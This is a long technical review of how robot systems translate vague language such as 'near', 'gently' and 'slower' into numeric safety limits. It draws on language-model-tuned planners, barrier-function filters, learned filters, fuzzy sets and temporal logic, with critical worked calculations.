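The buffer in Feng and colleagues' system is a limit that the filter tries to enforce without exception. In Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' system, the language model sets preferences. Their robot uses model predictive control, which repeatedly compares possible movements over a short period ahead and chooses the one with the lowest total cost. That cost is the sum of penalties for things such as leaving the path, missing the target speed and accelerating hard. Collision avoidance is a separate constraint that the language model can't change.

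Suppose a user says "keep more distance to people". The language model, GPT-4o-mini, checks the code of the current cost function to see whether the function can already satisfy the request. If not, the model writes a new function with a penalty that depends on the nearest person and a safe distance. It then provides the values in response to a further prompt.

Language models are unreliable at numerical tuning, so Martinez-Baselga and colleagues have the model rate the importance of each penalty from 0 to 10 instead of choosing its weight. The software then divides each rating by the average to get the weights. For a picture of a confined space, the model gave ratings of 8, 8, 6, 6 and 7, which become weights of about 1.14, 1.14, 0.86, 0.86 and 1. The model sets the safe distance and the target speed directly. In the researchers' experience, its values are reasonable for quantities with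 a physical meaning.

In ten trials of the instruction "Take more distance to humans", the model adjusted the settings correctly every time. A trial counted as correct if the values changed in the way the user intended, so increases of 10 cm and 2 m would presumably both have passed.

In simulated drives along a corridor with pedestrians, the robot averaged 2.49 m/s with no extra instruction, and its closest approach to a person averaged 0.22 m over ten runs. "Drive carefully" reduced the speed to 1.38 m/s, but the closest approach also shrank, to 0.15 m. The likely reason is that the cost function for following a path has penalties for the path, speed, acceleration and turning rate, but none for closeness to people. The model could make the robot slower and smoother, but it had no setting for adjusting the distance to people.

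When the instruction was "Try to keep a distance of at least 1.5m from pedestrians", the robot's closest approach averaged 1.16 m. One reason may be that the distance is only a preference, which the planner can trade against progress along the path. Another may be that the reported distances and the cost function use different measurements. The robot came within 15 cm of people without collisions, so the reported distances are probably gaps between the robot's edge and the person's, but the cost function uses the distance between their centres. If their radii add up to 0.4 m, a gap of 1.16 m is 1.56 m from centre to centre. The robot would then have done what the cost function required, though probably not what the user meant.

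The formula looks wrong as printed. It applies the penalty when the robot is farther away than the safe distance, which would draw it towards people. It also compares a squared distance with an unsquared one, so a setting of 1.5 would mean a distance of only about 1.22 m. These may be misprints, since the robot did keep its distance in the simulations. But a user who asks for more room never sees the formula, so they couldn't notice such an error in code a model had just written.

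Changing the robot's settings takes about 3 s, and a new cost function takes about 7 s. At 2.49 m/s, the robot travels more than 7 m before a settings change takes effect, so talking to it can set its general behaviour but can't replace an emergency stop.

A later paper, *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), uses a similar method. A model tunes a self-driving car's planner by setting whole-number weights from 0 to 10 and a set of decimal parameters. The model is also prompted to describe its changes "in simple human terms" and leave out weights, parameters and costs. A passenger who asks for more caution around cyclists would get an explanation that omits how much distance the car keeps from them, and so couldn't object that the distance is too short.

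*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a language model to write a binary cost function that returns 1 for an unsafe situation and 0 for a safe one. The engineers' prompt instructs the model to be "a little more conservative" and allows it to count situations close to a violation as unsafe. This instruction is vague because it leaves "a little" to the model's interpretation.

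### When the model picks a label

In the system that Brunke and colleagues built for a robot arm, the language model answers questions about what the arm is holding and what is on the table, but it does not output distances or speeds. For a cup of water and a laptop, it answers that holding the cup "above" the laptop is unsafe, that the arm should use "caution" near the laptop, and that the arm should not rotate the cup freely.

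The software has to turn "above the laptop" into a region of space. It takes the 3D points the cameras measured on the laptop, copies them upwards beyond the arm's reach, and fits smooth rounded shapes around them. The function h is zero on the surface of each shape and positive outside it. A control barrier function built from h then keeps the gripper out of the region.

The forbidden region is therefore only as wide as the laptop. The rule allows the arm to hold a cup just beyond the laptop's edge, because the cup is not above the laptop there. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the cup would need to be 32 cm away to keep the keyboard dry if the arm dropped it. The model could also mark "around" as unsafe, but then the engineers' definition of "around" would determine how far the region extends.

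"Caution" changes how fast the arm may approach the region and leaves its boundary where it was. Brunke and colleagues demonstrated this with the limit

dh/dt ≥ −h² normally, and dh/dt ≥ −h²/4 with caution.

At h = 0.5, the margin may shrink by at most 0.25 per second without caution and 0.0625 with it. If the arm always approaches as fast as the limit allows, h takes 9 s to fall from 1 to 0.1 without caution and 36 s with it. The engineers chose this factor of four. The language model normally switches caution on or off, but for this demonstration the engineers did so by hand to compare the arm's movements under the same rule.

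The same label sets different speed limits in centimetres per second for different objects, because h has no unit and depends on the size of the object. For a shape with an elliptical outline that extends 20 cm from its centre, h = 0.5 is about 4.5 cm from the surface when the gripper approaches from the side. The speed limit there is 2 cm/s normally and 0.5 cm/s with caution. For a shape twice as wide, the limits at the same 4.5 cm are about half as high. An inspector would therefore have to work out what "caution" means for each object.

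Brunke and colleagues compared the model's answers, again from GPT-4o, with a reference set of more than 50 constraints they had written themselves. When they asked for all the constraints in one prompt, the model found 78% of the reference set (recall), and 29% of the constraints it gave were in the set (precision). Asking about one pair of objects and relations at a time raised recall to 99% and precision to 60%.

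For safety, recall matters most, because a missed constraint could result in water on a laptop. But a precision of 60% means the model added two unnecessary constraints for every three correct ones, and on a crowded table these could leave the arm no room to move. The model may also do worse on new scenes, because the researchers adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on this set. In the robot experiments, they asked the model each question several times and took the majority answer.

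A person then steered the arm by remote control, with five runs for each combination of held object and scene. The table gives the share of time in which the arm violated at least one limit.

| Held object and scene | No filter | Filter for collisions only | Filter with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
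| Lit candle, laptop and books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge, which needed no special rules, but it did little for the candle. The zeros in the last column show that the filter reliably enforces its limits, but not that the limits are in the right place, because the system drew them itself. The filter also didn't slow people down in a bottle-moving task, where operators completed 132 moves per hour with it and 120 without it.

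Other systems also have the model supply only labels. In *VLSA* (2025), a vision-language model names the objects that could obstruct the robot, and a control barrier function keeps the robot away from them. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*, a preprint by Gu, Cheng and Gao that has not been peer reviewed, applies much the same method as Brunke and colleagues to a two-armed robot. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University plans to translate "Do not move the glass over the laptop" into avoid(above(glass, laptop)), which has no parameter for distance. *NORM-Nav* (2026) sorts speed instructions for a mobile robot into "quickly", "slowly" and "normal".

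Labels make a robot easier to check in advance. An engineer can measure how the arm behaves under "caution" and be confident that it will behave the same way whenever the model picks that label for a similar object. If the model picks the wrong label, the arm approaches four times faster than it should, which is a bad error but one the engineer can predict. A model that writes its own numbers could enter 0.5 m on one run and 0.05 m on another.

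A two-value label treats a butter knife and a pan of boiling oil alike if both call for caution. Brunke and colleagues note that engineers could ask the model for finer levels of caution. With enough levels, the model would in effect be choosing the number again, but within a range an engineer had approved. A system like Feng and colleagues' could get similar protection by rejecting any buffer outside a fixed range.

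### Rules from a camera image

Feng and colleagues' robot waits for an instruction from a person, and Brunke and colleagues' model needs a description of the scene, which a person or a VLM can write. CORE, by Ravichandran and colleagues, starts with only general guidance such as "follow pedestrian social norms" and looks for hazards itself while the robot drives.

A VLM examines the camera image and writes a list of safe and unsafe regions, using four operators.

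- ON(floor) selects the pixels that show the floor. The model uses this operator for surfaces and judges whether they are meant for travel.
- NEAR(desk) selects the pixels that show the desk, and marks an object the robot could hit.
- AROUND(wet floor sign) selects the sign and a band around it, for hazards and for people's personal space.
- BETWEEN(cones) selects the whole area spanned by a group of objects, such as a line of cones that closes off an aisle.

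The system subtracts the unsafe regions from the safe ones and projects the result onto a map with 20 cm cells. A control barrier function then limits how fast the robot can approach the boundary. With the constant the researchers chose, the limit is 0.25 m/s when the robot is 1 m away.

In ordinary English, an object can be near a desk without touching it. The prompt describes NEAR as an "immediate physical collision buffer", but the code gives it no extra margin, so the forbidden region is just the desk, the same as for ON. AROUND does have a margin, but engineers fixed it at 50 pixels in the image, so its width in metres depends on how far away the object is. The VLM gives a forklift a margin and a trolley none, but it can't give the forklift a wider margin than it gives a wet floor sign.

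Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area, running each of 12 tasks five times. In half of the tasks, the robot's planned route was unsafe because, for example, it passed within a metre of a working forklift or cut across the grass. In the other half, the route was acceptable and the filter was supposed to let the robot continue.

CORE succeeded in 95% of the 60 runs. A version given the correct rules in advance succeeded in 98.3%, and a filter that checked only for collisions succeeded in 50%, because it allowed every unsafe action. Another version used a language model to write rules before the robot set off, without seeing the surroundings. Its rules were generic, such as avoiding "hazard indicators", and helped only in obvious cases. It succeeded in 55% of the runs and stopped only 5 of the 30 unsafe ones, while CORE stopped 28.

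This is good evidence that rules must depend on the scene. It is weaker evidence against human designers, because a language model wrote the blind rules and no engineer who knew the hospital had a chance to improve them. The version with the correct rules did slightly better than CORE, so a designer who knows the site can still help.

On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 runs on safe tasks and 13 of 15 on unsafe tasks. Most failures came from misjudging where a hazard was or failing to detect it. In one run, the VLM's rules were so strict that they blocked a safe route.

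The VLM takes about 4.4 s per answer. The robot moves roughly 1.5 m in that time at its top speed of 0.35 m/s, so it has to detect hazards from some distance away. In one hospital run, the VLM listed a bin and a table as obstacles but left out a wet floor sign visible in the same image. No later part of the system could correct the omission, because the filter enforces only the rules it receives.

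Ravichandran and colleagues also calculated a guarantee that the robot will complete 90% of its journeys without entering an unsafe region. They assume that the VLM detects a hazard at least 75% of the time, and that the robot gets three looks at it while covering 4 m. If the looks are independent, the chance of missing the hazard all three times is at most 0.25³, or about 1.6%. If the VLM always fails on a quarter of scenes and always succeeds on the rest, more looks don't help, and the guarantee falls to 75%. Both figures account only for detection failures, so they hold only if the band around each detected hazard is wide enough.

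### Older models in newer systems

The main results here come from models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Feng and colleagues and Brunke and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used its smaller version. CORE appeared in 2026 but runs on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025, compressed to run in about 20 GB of memory. Stronger models would probably miss fewer wet floor signs. They might also choose better distances, but these experiments can't show whether they would.

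A newer model is not always better for a robot. Ravichandran and colleagues compared five open models on 100 images. Gemma 3 27B identified the right regions in 88% of cases and took 4.1 s on average. Qwen3-VL 30B, which came out later, did so in 75% of cases and took 26.6 s because it reasons at length before it answers. A robot moving at 0.35 m/s would travel more than 9 m in that time.

The prompt required Gemma 3 27B to give a short justification before listing its regions. Without this step, its accuracy fell from 91% to 61% on safe regions and from 85% to 77% on unsafe regions. An engineer who replaces the model or shortens the prompt to save time may therefore change where the robot will go, even if the constants stay the same.

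Better models also can't correct a limit that the engineers set. CORE will widen the region around people in a hospital corridor by the same 50-pixel setting, however well the VLM recognizes that they need space.

### Limits that nobody writes down

Some systems set the limit from the camera image, without the model or an engineer stating a distance. Santos and colleagues used an object detector that takes a description and draws a box around whatever matches it in the image. The robot treats the floor under the box as forbidden, so the limit depends on what the detector matches to the description.

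The test used two phrases for the same workout corner in a simulated living room. When the instruction was to avoid the "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times the size of the true one. When it was to avoid the "exercise station", the area was 4.04 times the true size, because the detector included most of the room. The vaguer phrase made the robot more cautious, which in practice would leave the owner with an uncleaned room. The added caution was accidental, since nothing in the method makes vague wording produce a larger box.

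*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a neural network to act as the filter. The network receives the camera image and the user's rule in words, estimates whether the planned action would lead to a violation, and supplies a safer action if so. Earlier learned filters usually had to be redesigned or retrained for each new rule, whereas this one accepts the rule as an input. In Feng and colleagues' system, a user who finds the robot too close to the bed can look up the buffer and change it from 0.5 m to 1 m. The neural network has no such setting to read or correct. Its cut-off for "near" depends on its training, and a user can find it only by moving the robot closer until the filter reacts.

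## Learning what the words mean from people and demonstrations

Engineers can also get a number for a word like "near" from the people who use it. "Near" means what it does because English speakers apply it to some distances and not to others, so their judgements are the most direct evidence of where it stops applying. Williamson holds that the word has a hidden boundary, but even on his view that boundary depends on how speakers use the word.

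The argument is even stronger when one person gives a rule to one robot. If a nurse tells a robot to stay away from a bed and then complains that it is too close, it hardly matters that most English speakers would have accepted the distance. The nurse can label examples as near or not near, correct the robot while it moves, or guide its arm through the task by hand.

### A probability that "near" applies

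*Generalized Grounding Graphs* (Kollar, Tellex and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that follows commands such as "Put the red block near the blue block". In many earlier systems, a designer had to write the rule for "near". This system learns what the word means from examples. Each example pairs a phrase with an object, a place or a movement, and is labeled 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

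For a phrase such as "near the truck", the software measures geometric features, including distance, and divides each measurement into ranges. It then combines every range with every word in the training set. One of the resulting yes-or-no features might be true only if the phrase contains "near" and the distance is under 20 cm. There are 147,274 such features, and training gives each one a weight. In simplified form, the probability that the phrase fits is

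p = 1 / (1 + e^(−W)),

where W is the sum of the weights of all the features that are true.

Suppose that only distance matters and training gives "near" a weight of 2 below 20 cm, 0 from 20 to 40 cm, and −2 beyond that. The probability that a cup is near a laptop is then 88% in the closest range, 50% in the middle one and 12% in the farthest.

A robot that has to put one block near another doesn't need a threshold. It multiplies the probabilities for all the phrases in the command and looks for the most probable combination of objects, places and movements. A safety rule does need a threshold, because it has to separate forbidden places from allowed ones, so the engineer must choose a percentage instead of a distance. If the engineer forbids every place where "near" has a probability above 30%, the cup must stay at least 40 cm from the laptop, while a limit of 60% lets it come as close as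 20 cm.

Kollar and colleagues collected 285 commands by showing 45 people videos of a simulated forklift and asking them to type a command that would make an expert operator do the same thing. The researchers labelled what the phrases in the commands referred to, and the software created non-matching examples by pairing phrases with random objects, places or movements.

On videos kept out of training, the system judged 86% of phrases correctly. It did best on noun phrases such as "the tire pallet" (91%) and worst on phrases that describe a place (70%). Safety rules depend heavily on phrases that describe a place. More data of the same kind might not help much, since the overall error stopped falling after about 1,000 of the 3,000 labelled phrases.

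The random examples don't help much in finding a threshold. A place chosen at random is often far from the truck, and knowing that 10 m is not "near" doesn't help much in deciding whether 1 m is. A better set would include many borderline cases, such as a cup 20, 25, 30 and 35 cm from a laptop, labeled by several people.

### "A little" and "much"

People often avoid absolute thresholds by speaking in comparisons. Someone who says "slower" doesn't have to know how fast the robot is moving or what speed counts as slow.

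Spiegel and Konidaris (2021), in *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs*, turn such remarks into changes in a robot's settings. Write τ for the settings of a skill, such as the target of a throw, and l for the remark. After each attempt, the robot updates its settings by

τ_new = τ + Λ(l, τ),

where Λ (lambda) is a function that the software learns in advance. The remark enters as one number for each pair of opposites, with "a little" counting as 1 and "much" as 3. "A little higher and much more to the left" becomes (1, −3), which the software then rescales to values between −1 and 1.

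To learn Λ, the software runs the skill with two settings and gets a description of how the results differ. After enough pairs, it can estimate which change in settings matches each description. The 3 for "much" is only a position on a scale, and the examples determine how many centimetres it stands for.

Spiegel and Konidaris tested adverb feedback, such as "much lower", in simulations of throwing a ball at a wall and hitting a puck with a robot arm. With this feedback, the ball task took 2.1 attempts on average and the puck task 3.6. A standard search method, which tries variations and receives a numerical score for each, needed 34.1 and 16.3. This is probably because a score shows only how bad an attempt was, while "much lower" also shows which way to adjust.

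Only the puck task used human judgements. Crowd workers compared 50 pairs of pictures and rated how much higher, lower or farther to each side the second puck was. For the ball task, the researchers wrote a rule to produce the labels. If a throw took 4 seconds to reach the wall, for example, the time had to change by more than 1.2 seconds to count as "much" faster or slower. This is another threshold a designer fixed in advance, so the ball task shows that the method can learn a definition of "much", but not that it learns what people mean by the word.

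### Halving the force

Relative commands are especially useful when a robot touches someone, because few people could say how many newtons they want. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, built a system called BRIDGE that adjusts a robot's movements while it scratches, feeds or washes a person. The language model GPT-4.1 converts each of the person's remarks into a multiplier for the planned speed or force, or for how strongly the path bends towards a part of the body. If a remark is unclear, the model asks a question.

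By default, "gentler" halves the force and "harder" doubles it. The model can choose a smaller change for "slightly" and a larger one for "much", up to a factor of about 3 in either direction.

Suppose a robot is wiping someone's arm with a force of 8 N. The person says "gentler", and the force drops to 4 N. They then say "a bit gentler still", and the model might divide the force by 1.25, giving 3.2 N. If that is too light, the person can say "undo that", and the model multiplies the force by 1.25 to restore 4 N.

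If the robot had started at 30 N, the same first two remarks would have reduced its force only to 12 N. A robot can follow the instruction "gentler" without a threshold, but the resulting force depends on the starting force, which somebody else chose.

The changes also accumulate, so a designer needs an absolute maximum force as well as a limit on each change. Three requests for "much harder", each tripling the force, would raise it from 8 N to 216 N if the motors could deliver it. That is more than four times the 50 N limit for the weakest class of industrial robots. Wang and colleagues capped the robot's speed at 0.1 m/s but mention no fixed cap on force.

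Some commands combine a relative word with a vague place, as in "move faster near my wrist". BRIDGE then multiplies the speed at a distance r from the wrist by

1 + (k − 1) e^(−r² / 2σ²),

where k is the model's multiplier and σ (sigma) determines how quickly the effect fades. With k = 2 and a starting speed of 3 cm/s, the robot moves at 6 cm/s at the wrist, 4.8 cm/s at 7 cm and 3.4 cm/s at 14 cm. The researchers set σ to 7 cm after pilot tests. "Faster" adapts to the user's remark, but "near" has the same width for everyone.

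### Measuring "gently"

A description alone may not settle what someone means by "gently". In *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication*, Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues (2025) describe a physical therapist who tells a patient that she will lift their leg gently. The patient may wonder how gentle that is, and the therapist shows them by starting to lift.

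Their study therefore recorded the whole curve of force over several seconds, in three directions. Ten people aged 21 to 32 took part. In one procedure, each person received 42 phrases, such as "smoothly right", and moved a robot arm the way they thought fit each phrase. In the other, they held the arm while it pushed or pulled them with a random force between 0.5 and 15 N for 1 to 4 seconds, then described what they felt using 18 direction words and 12 modifiers. The modifiers included "softly", "lightly" and "harshly" but not "gently".

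A force curve shows differences between pushes that a single number can't. A steady push of 2 N for 4 seconds has the same impulse (force multiplied by time) as one of 8 N for 1 second, but few people would call them equally soft. A simple baseline that kept only the final impulse reproduced the participants' force curves much less accurately than the neural networks did.

The main model learns to represent each phrase and each force curve as 16 numbers, with matching phrases and curves close together, so it can translate either one into the other. Tejwani and colleagues scored the model's descriptions by similarity of meaning to the participants' own words, with 1 as a perfect match. The best version scored 0.78 for whole phrases and 0.58 for modifiers. The phrase score is the average of the direction and modifier scores, so the direction score must have been about 0.98. The model nearly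 always recognized the force's direction but was much less reliable at describing its strength or manner. When the researchers removed one modifier at a time from training and tested the model on it, the best phrase score fell to 0.68.

The results don't provide a value in newtons for "softly", because the researchers rescaled the forces to remove differences in strength between participants. Suppose one person's forces range from 2 to 10 N and another's from 5 to 25 N. If the software rescales both ranges to run from 0 to 1, 4 N from the first person and 10 N from the second both become 0.25. The model can learn that "softly" is low in a person's range, but a robot would need the range to calculate a force.

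This rescaling removes the differences that a personal threshold would have to capture. Tejwani and colleagues note that one phrase, such as "gently left", could correspond to "remarkably different force profiles across users".

### Four newtons or fifteen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report forces in newtons in *Tabero*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up groceries and put them in a basket, following instructions such as "softly pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". The model receives camera images, the instruction and signals from touch sensors in the gripper's fingertips, and predicts where the gripper should go and how hard it should squeeze.

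To create examples of firm and gentle grasps, the researchers replayed the same recorded movements with different gripper settings. The grip force is roughly the gripper's stiffness multiplied by how far the fingers try to close beyond the object's surface. Trying to close 1 cm past the surface gives 20 N at the full stiffness of 2,000 N/m and 2 N at a tenth of that stiffness. The researchers added "firmly" or "tightly" to the instructions for grasps at full stiffness, and "gently" or "softly" to those for grasps at the reduced setting.

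They then tested the trained model on these four words and on two that were not in its training data. Mean grip force is averaged over the time the fingers touch the object, and peak grip force is the average of the highest 5% of grip forces in a run.

| Word in the instruction | Success rate | Mean grip force | Peak grip force |
|---|---|---|---|
| firmly, tightly | 86% | 32.4 N | 62.7 N |
| gently, softly | 52% | 3.7 N | 11.4 N |
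| lightly (unseen) | 61% | 14.5 N | 40.8 N |
| forcefully (unseen) | 64% | 18.1 N | 49.7 N |

The model clearly distinguishes the words it was trained on. But the 3.7 N figure doesn't show what people mean by "gently", because the researchers chose the stiffness setting for that word. When they set "gently" to a quarter of full stiffness instead of a tenth, the mean grip force was 8.5 N and the success rate was 79%. An engineer looking for a threshold for "gently" could therefore find two different numbers in the same paper.

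Wu and colleagues say that the forces for the unseen words "align with their meanings". The order is right, since "lightly" gets less force than "forcefully". But "lightly" gets almost four times as much force as "gently", although most English speakers would treat the two words as close in meaning. The force for "forcefully" is almost exactly halfway between the trained forces for "gently" and "firmly", when it should be at least as strong as the force for "firmly".

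Two other versions of the model, which receive touch information in different forms, separate the unseen words even less. One used 9.5 N for "lightly" and 11.0 N for "forcefully", and the other used 10.6 N and 11.8 N. This is probably because the model falls back on a medium force when it doesn't recognize the adverb. A user who says "lightly" instead of "gently" therefore gets a much firmer grip without warning, which is dangerous for a safety rule.

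The low success rate for "gently" reveals another difficulty, which is that an instruction like "Hold the glass gently" needs a minimum force as well as a maximum. A cup placed too far from the laptop is merely inconvenient, but a glass held too lightly slips. Both limits depend on how heavy and slippery the glass is. Brief squeezes also don't show up in the average force. A safety limit of 5 N would allow the mean of 3.7 N but not the peaks of 11.4 N.

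The model can learn the difference between "gently" and "firmly" only if its training includes force. In another test, the recordings contained only open and close commands for the gripper, and the model had no touch input. It used 34.6 N for "gently" and 35.8 N for "firmly". Wu and colleagues attribute this failure to the missing touch feedback, but the force targets in training seem to matter more, because a version that had learned to predict forces without touch input still averaged 3.1 N for gentle instructions and 30.4 N for firm ones.

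A general-purpose model may not need such training to get the direction of a change right. *Replanning Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision–Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual–Correction* (Kato, Kiyokawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which a vision–language model was given the permitted ranges for a gripper's force and opening width. The model reduced the force for "hold it lightly" and increased both settings for "hold it firmly". It made smaller changes for "loosen it slightly" and "tighten it a little".

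Kato and colleagues report no forces in newtons for this test, so it can't show whether "lightly" was light enough. The larger opening for "firmly" is also odd, since opening a gripper normally loosens its hold. Kato and colleagues point out that instructions such as "a little more to the left" have no correct number against which to check a robot's response. They suggest learning a numerical range for each user. "Lightly" might then mean 2 to 4 N for one worker and 5 to 8 N for another.

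### Whose comfort, and how close

People also differ in how close they are happy to let a robot come. In *GPTAlly*, Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues try to adapt a robot arm to these differences. Their system calculates a danger score between 0 and 1 from the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest part of the person's body, and stops the arm when the score exceeds 0.8. GPT-4 adjusts the score with a factor between 0 and 2, based on what the person says. Saying "I am not confident around robots" should raise the factor, so the arm slows down and stops earlier.

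Bastin and colleagues asked 32 people to choose a factor for each of 12 statements and compared their average answers with GPT-4's. The two sets of answers followed a similar trend, and GPT-4 raised the factor for someone who said they were heartbroken. But a model can match the average of 32 people and still be wrong about most of them. The participants also answered through online forms, and someone with a robot arm moving towards their hand might answer differently.

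The factor has no unit, so we can't tell from the study how many centimetres of space people want. Researchers could measure this directly by having the robot approach each person slowly until they say "stop". Suppose the stopping distances followed a bell curve with an average of 60 cm and a standard deviation of 20 cm. A robot that kept 60 cm away would be too close for half the people, and it would have to keep about 93 cm away to satisfy 95% of them. If it learned each person's distance, it could come closer to those who don't mind.

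However, comfort is a poor guide to some dangers. In the factory example above, the robot needed a gap of at least 0.89 m to stop in time. Someone who feels relaxed at 30 cm still needs that gap, because the robot's braking distance doesn't depend on how they feel. In Bastin and colleagues' system, a confident remark can lower the danger score and so let the arm move faster near the person. It would be safer to let people's words increase the physically required distance but never reduce it.

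People who know what a word means may still misjudge the physical risk. For example, a person may be the best authority on what they mean by "away from the laptop" but not know how far water spreads when a cup falls.

### After the first mistake

Learning safety limits from corrections is risky because each correction comes after the mistake. The user says "too close" only once the cup is too close to the keyboard, and water may already have spilled by then. Spiegel and Konidaris's robot starts with random settings and receives its first comment after a complete attempt, which is acceptable for a puck but not for a pan of hot oil.

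BRIDGE accepts remarks while the robot is moving and takes 1.7 seconds on average to apply them. The robot pauses while it processes a remark. Other systems are slower. For example, Kato and colleagues' robot, which corrects the position of its grip, took about 30 seconds from instruction to movement with the main model they tested. In both cases, the person has to notice the problem and finish speaking before the robot can respond.

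The best reply is to start with a very cautious limit and let the user loosen it. Wang and colleagues' study provides some evidence that people will do this. Eighteen adults aged 74 to 90 tried the system, and in the feeding task the researchers deliberately set the robot to start slowly to give them a reason to adjust it. The participants raised its speed to three or four times the starting value. With the default multiplier, just two requests for "faster" quadruple the speed.

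Starting cautiously works for "slowly" and "away from", where the cautious direction is clear. It is harder for grip force, because a robot that started with the lightest possible grip would drop things.

Another problem is that the robot's caution often inconveniences its owner, while accidents are rare. Each time the robot takes a long way round the laptop, the owner has a reason to reduce the distance it keeps, but gets no warning when that distance becomes too short. If one trip in 20 at the new distance ended in a spill, there would still be about a one in five chance that the first 30 trips went well, and the owner would then have good reason to trust a bad limit. A robot that starts out cautious therefore needs an absolute limit that no series of requests can cross.

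People may also not notice when a correction has failed. In one condition of Wang and colleagues' study, the robot paused when someone spoke but then continued as before. Participants easily noticed this in the scratching task, where the robot had to reach a marked spot. In the washing task, where they were trying to adjust the force, at least three quarters rated their success at 5 or more out of 7, and the ratings didn't differ significantly from those for the working system. Some said they had felt the force change.

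Corrections can be weak evidence of what "gentler" means. If a person says nothing more after the robot reduces its force from 8 to 4 N, the robot may conclude that they wanted 4 N, but they might have been just as satisfied with 8 N.

### What a demonstration leaves out

Demonstrations avoid the first mistake, because a person performs the task before the robot does. But they don't show what the person would have refused to do. Suppose a person carries a cup past a laptop 20 times and never comes closer than 45 cm. They may consider 44 cm too close, or they may have been following the edge of the desk. If they obeyed their own rule throughout, the smallest distance they would accept is at most 45 cm, but it could be 15 cm.

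To be safe, a robot can treat the smallest distance it has seen in demonstrations as the minimum allowed. This restricts its movement somewhat but keeps it within what the person has done. It also depends on the demonstrator never making a mistake, since one careless pass at 10 cm would permanently lower the limit to 10 cm. Using the average distance instead would protect against such mistakes but forbid many of the movements the person had just demonstrated.

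Demonstrations and corrections together narrow the range of possible thresholds from both sides. If the person carried the cup past at 45 cm and objected when the robot came within 20 cm, the threshold is between those distances. The robot could then hold an empty cup at 32.5 cm and ask whether that is too close. Each answer halves the remaining range, so five answers would reduce it from 25 cm to less than 1 cm.

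If "near" behaves like the blue and green shades in Raffman's experiment, a robot that asks the same questions in the opposite order could end up with a different threshold. The last few answers would therefore probably mean little, so it makes more sense for the robot to stop after two or three and use the more cautious end of the range.

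## Yes-or-no limits and degrees of violation

Once someone has set a threshold, an engineer must still decide how the software treats a robot that crosses it. If a cup of water must stay 20 cm from a laptop, a cup at 19 cm and a cup at 2 cm both break the rule. The software can treat the two cases alike, or it can count the 2 cm case as much worse. This decision can change the route a robot learns to take past the laptop, even if the threshold stays the same.

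### Degrees of "near"

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) defines a fuzzy set as a class of objects "with a continuum of grades of membership". A fuzzy set of nearby objects gives a cup a grade between 0 and 1 based on its distance, while an ordinary set either contains the cup or doesn't. The curve that assigns a grade to every distance is called the membership function.

A designer might decide that a cup within 10 cm of a laptop is fully near it (grade 1), that a cup beyond 50 cm isn't near it at all (grade 0), and that the grade falls in a straight line in between. For a distance d between 10 and 50 cm, the grade is then

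near(d) = (50 − d) / 40.

A cup at 20 cm gets a grade of 0.75, a cup at 30 cm gets 0.5 and a cup at 40 cm gets 0.25. The one-centimetre argument is much weaker here because each centimetre lowers the grade by 0.025, and no single centimetre turns "near" into "not near".

Words such as "very" change the curve, usually by squaring the grade, an operation that the encyclopedia article *Fuzzy set* calls concentration. The cup at 20 cm is then "very near" to degree 0.56, and the cup at 30 cm to degree 0.25. But squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so a cup 10 cm away is as fully "very near" as one touching the laptop, which few English speakers would accept.

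Engineers have used fuzzy sets in robots that take spoken commands, because a grade can blend two behaviours. Suppose a user says "go slowly when you are near the laptop", and the designer sets 5 cm/s as slow and 50 cm/s as normal. The robot can then move at

5 × near(d) + 50 × (1 − near(d)) cm/s,

which is 27.5 cm/s at 30 cm and 26.4 cm/s at 29 cm. With a sharp threshold at 30 cm, the speed would drop from 50 to 5 cm/s over the same centimetre. If the user says "very near" instead, the squared grade gives 38.8 cm/s at 30 cm, so the robot slows down less at that distance.

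These grades differ from probabilities. When the system that Kollar and colleagues built gives "near the truck" a probability of 50%, that number expresses uncertainty about whether the phrase fits. A grade of 0.5 involves no such uncertainty, because the cup is in plain view at 30 cm and is near to a middling degree.

With the curve, as with an intermediate band, the designer has to justify two end points instead of one threshold. The designer also has to choose the curve's shape. A rule that forbids some positions still needs a cut-off, as it does with Kollar and colleagues' probabilities, and a cut-off at a grade of 0.5 puts the limit back at 30 cm.

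### A score for the whole movement

A fuzzy grade describes one moment, but a safety rule usually covers a whole movement. Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about how measured quantities change over time, such as "the distance is always at least 20 cm" or "the cup eventually reaches the shelf". Each rule has a robustness score, which is positive if the robot follows the rule and negative if it breaks it, and the size of the score shows by how much.

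For the rule that the distance d must always be at least θ, the score is the smallest margin at any time t:

robustness = min over t of (d(t) − θ).

If a cup passes the laptop at 35, 24 and 28 cm and θ is 20 cm, the margins are 15, 4 and 8 cm, and the robustness is the smallest margin, 4 cm. If the second distance were 17 cm, the robustness would be −3 cm. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin, because the condition needs to hold only once.

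When a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the lower of the two scores. If one condition limits distance and the other limits speed, the scores are in different units and can't be compared directly, which is also a problem with Feng and colleagues' formulas. Designers can first divide each margin by a typical value, but the choice of these values determines how many centimetres count as much as a given change in speed.

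### Reward under a budget

Many robots now learn their movements through reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for progress on the task. It uses these rewards to gradually adjust its policy, the function that picks an action for each situation. A designer can add a safety rule by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the robot breaks the rule.

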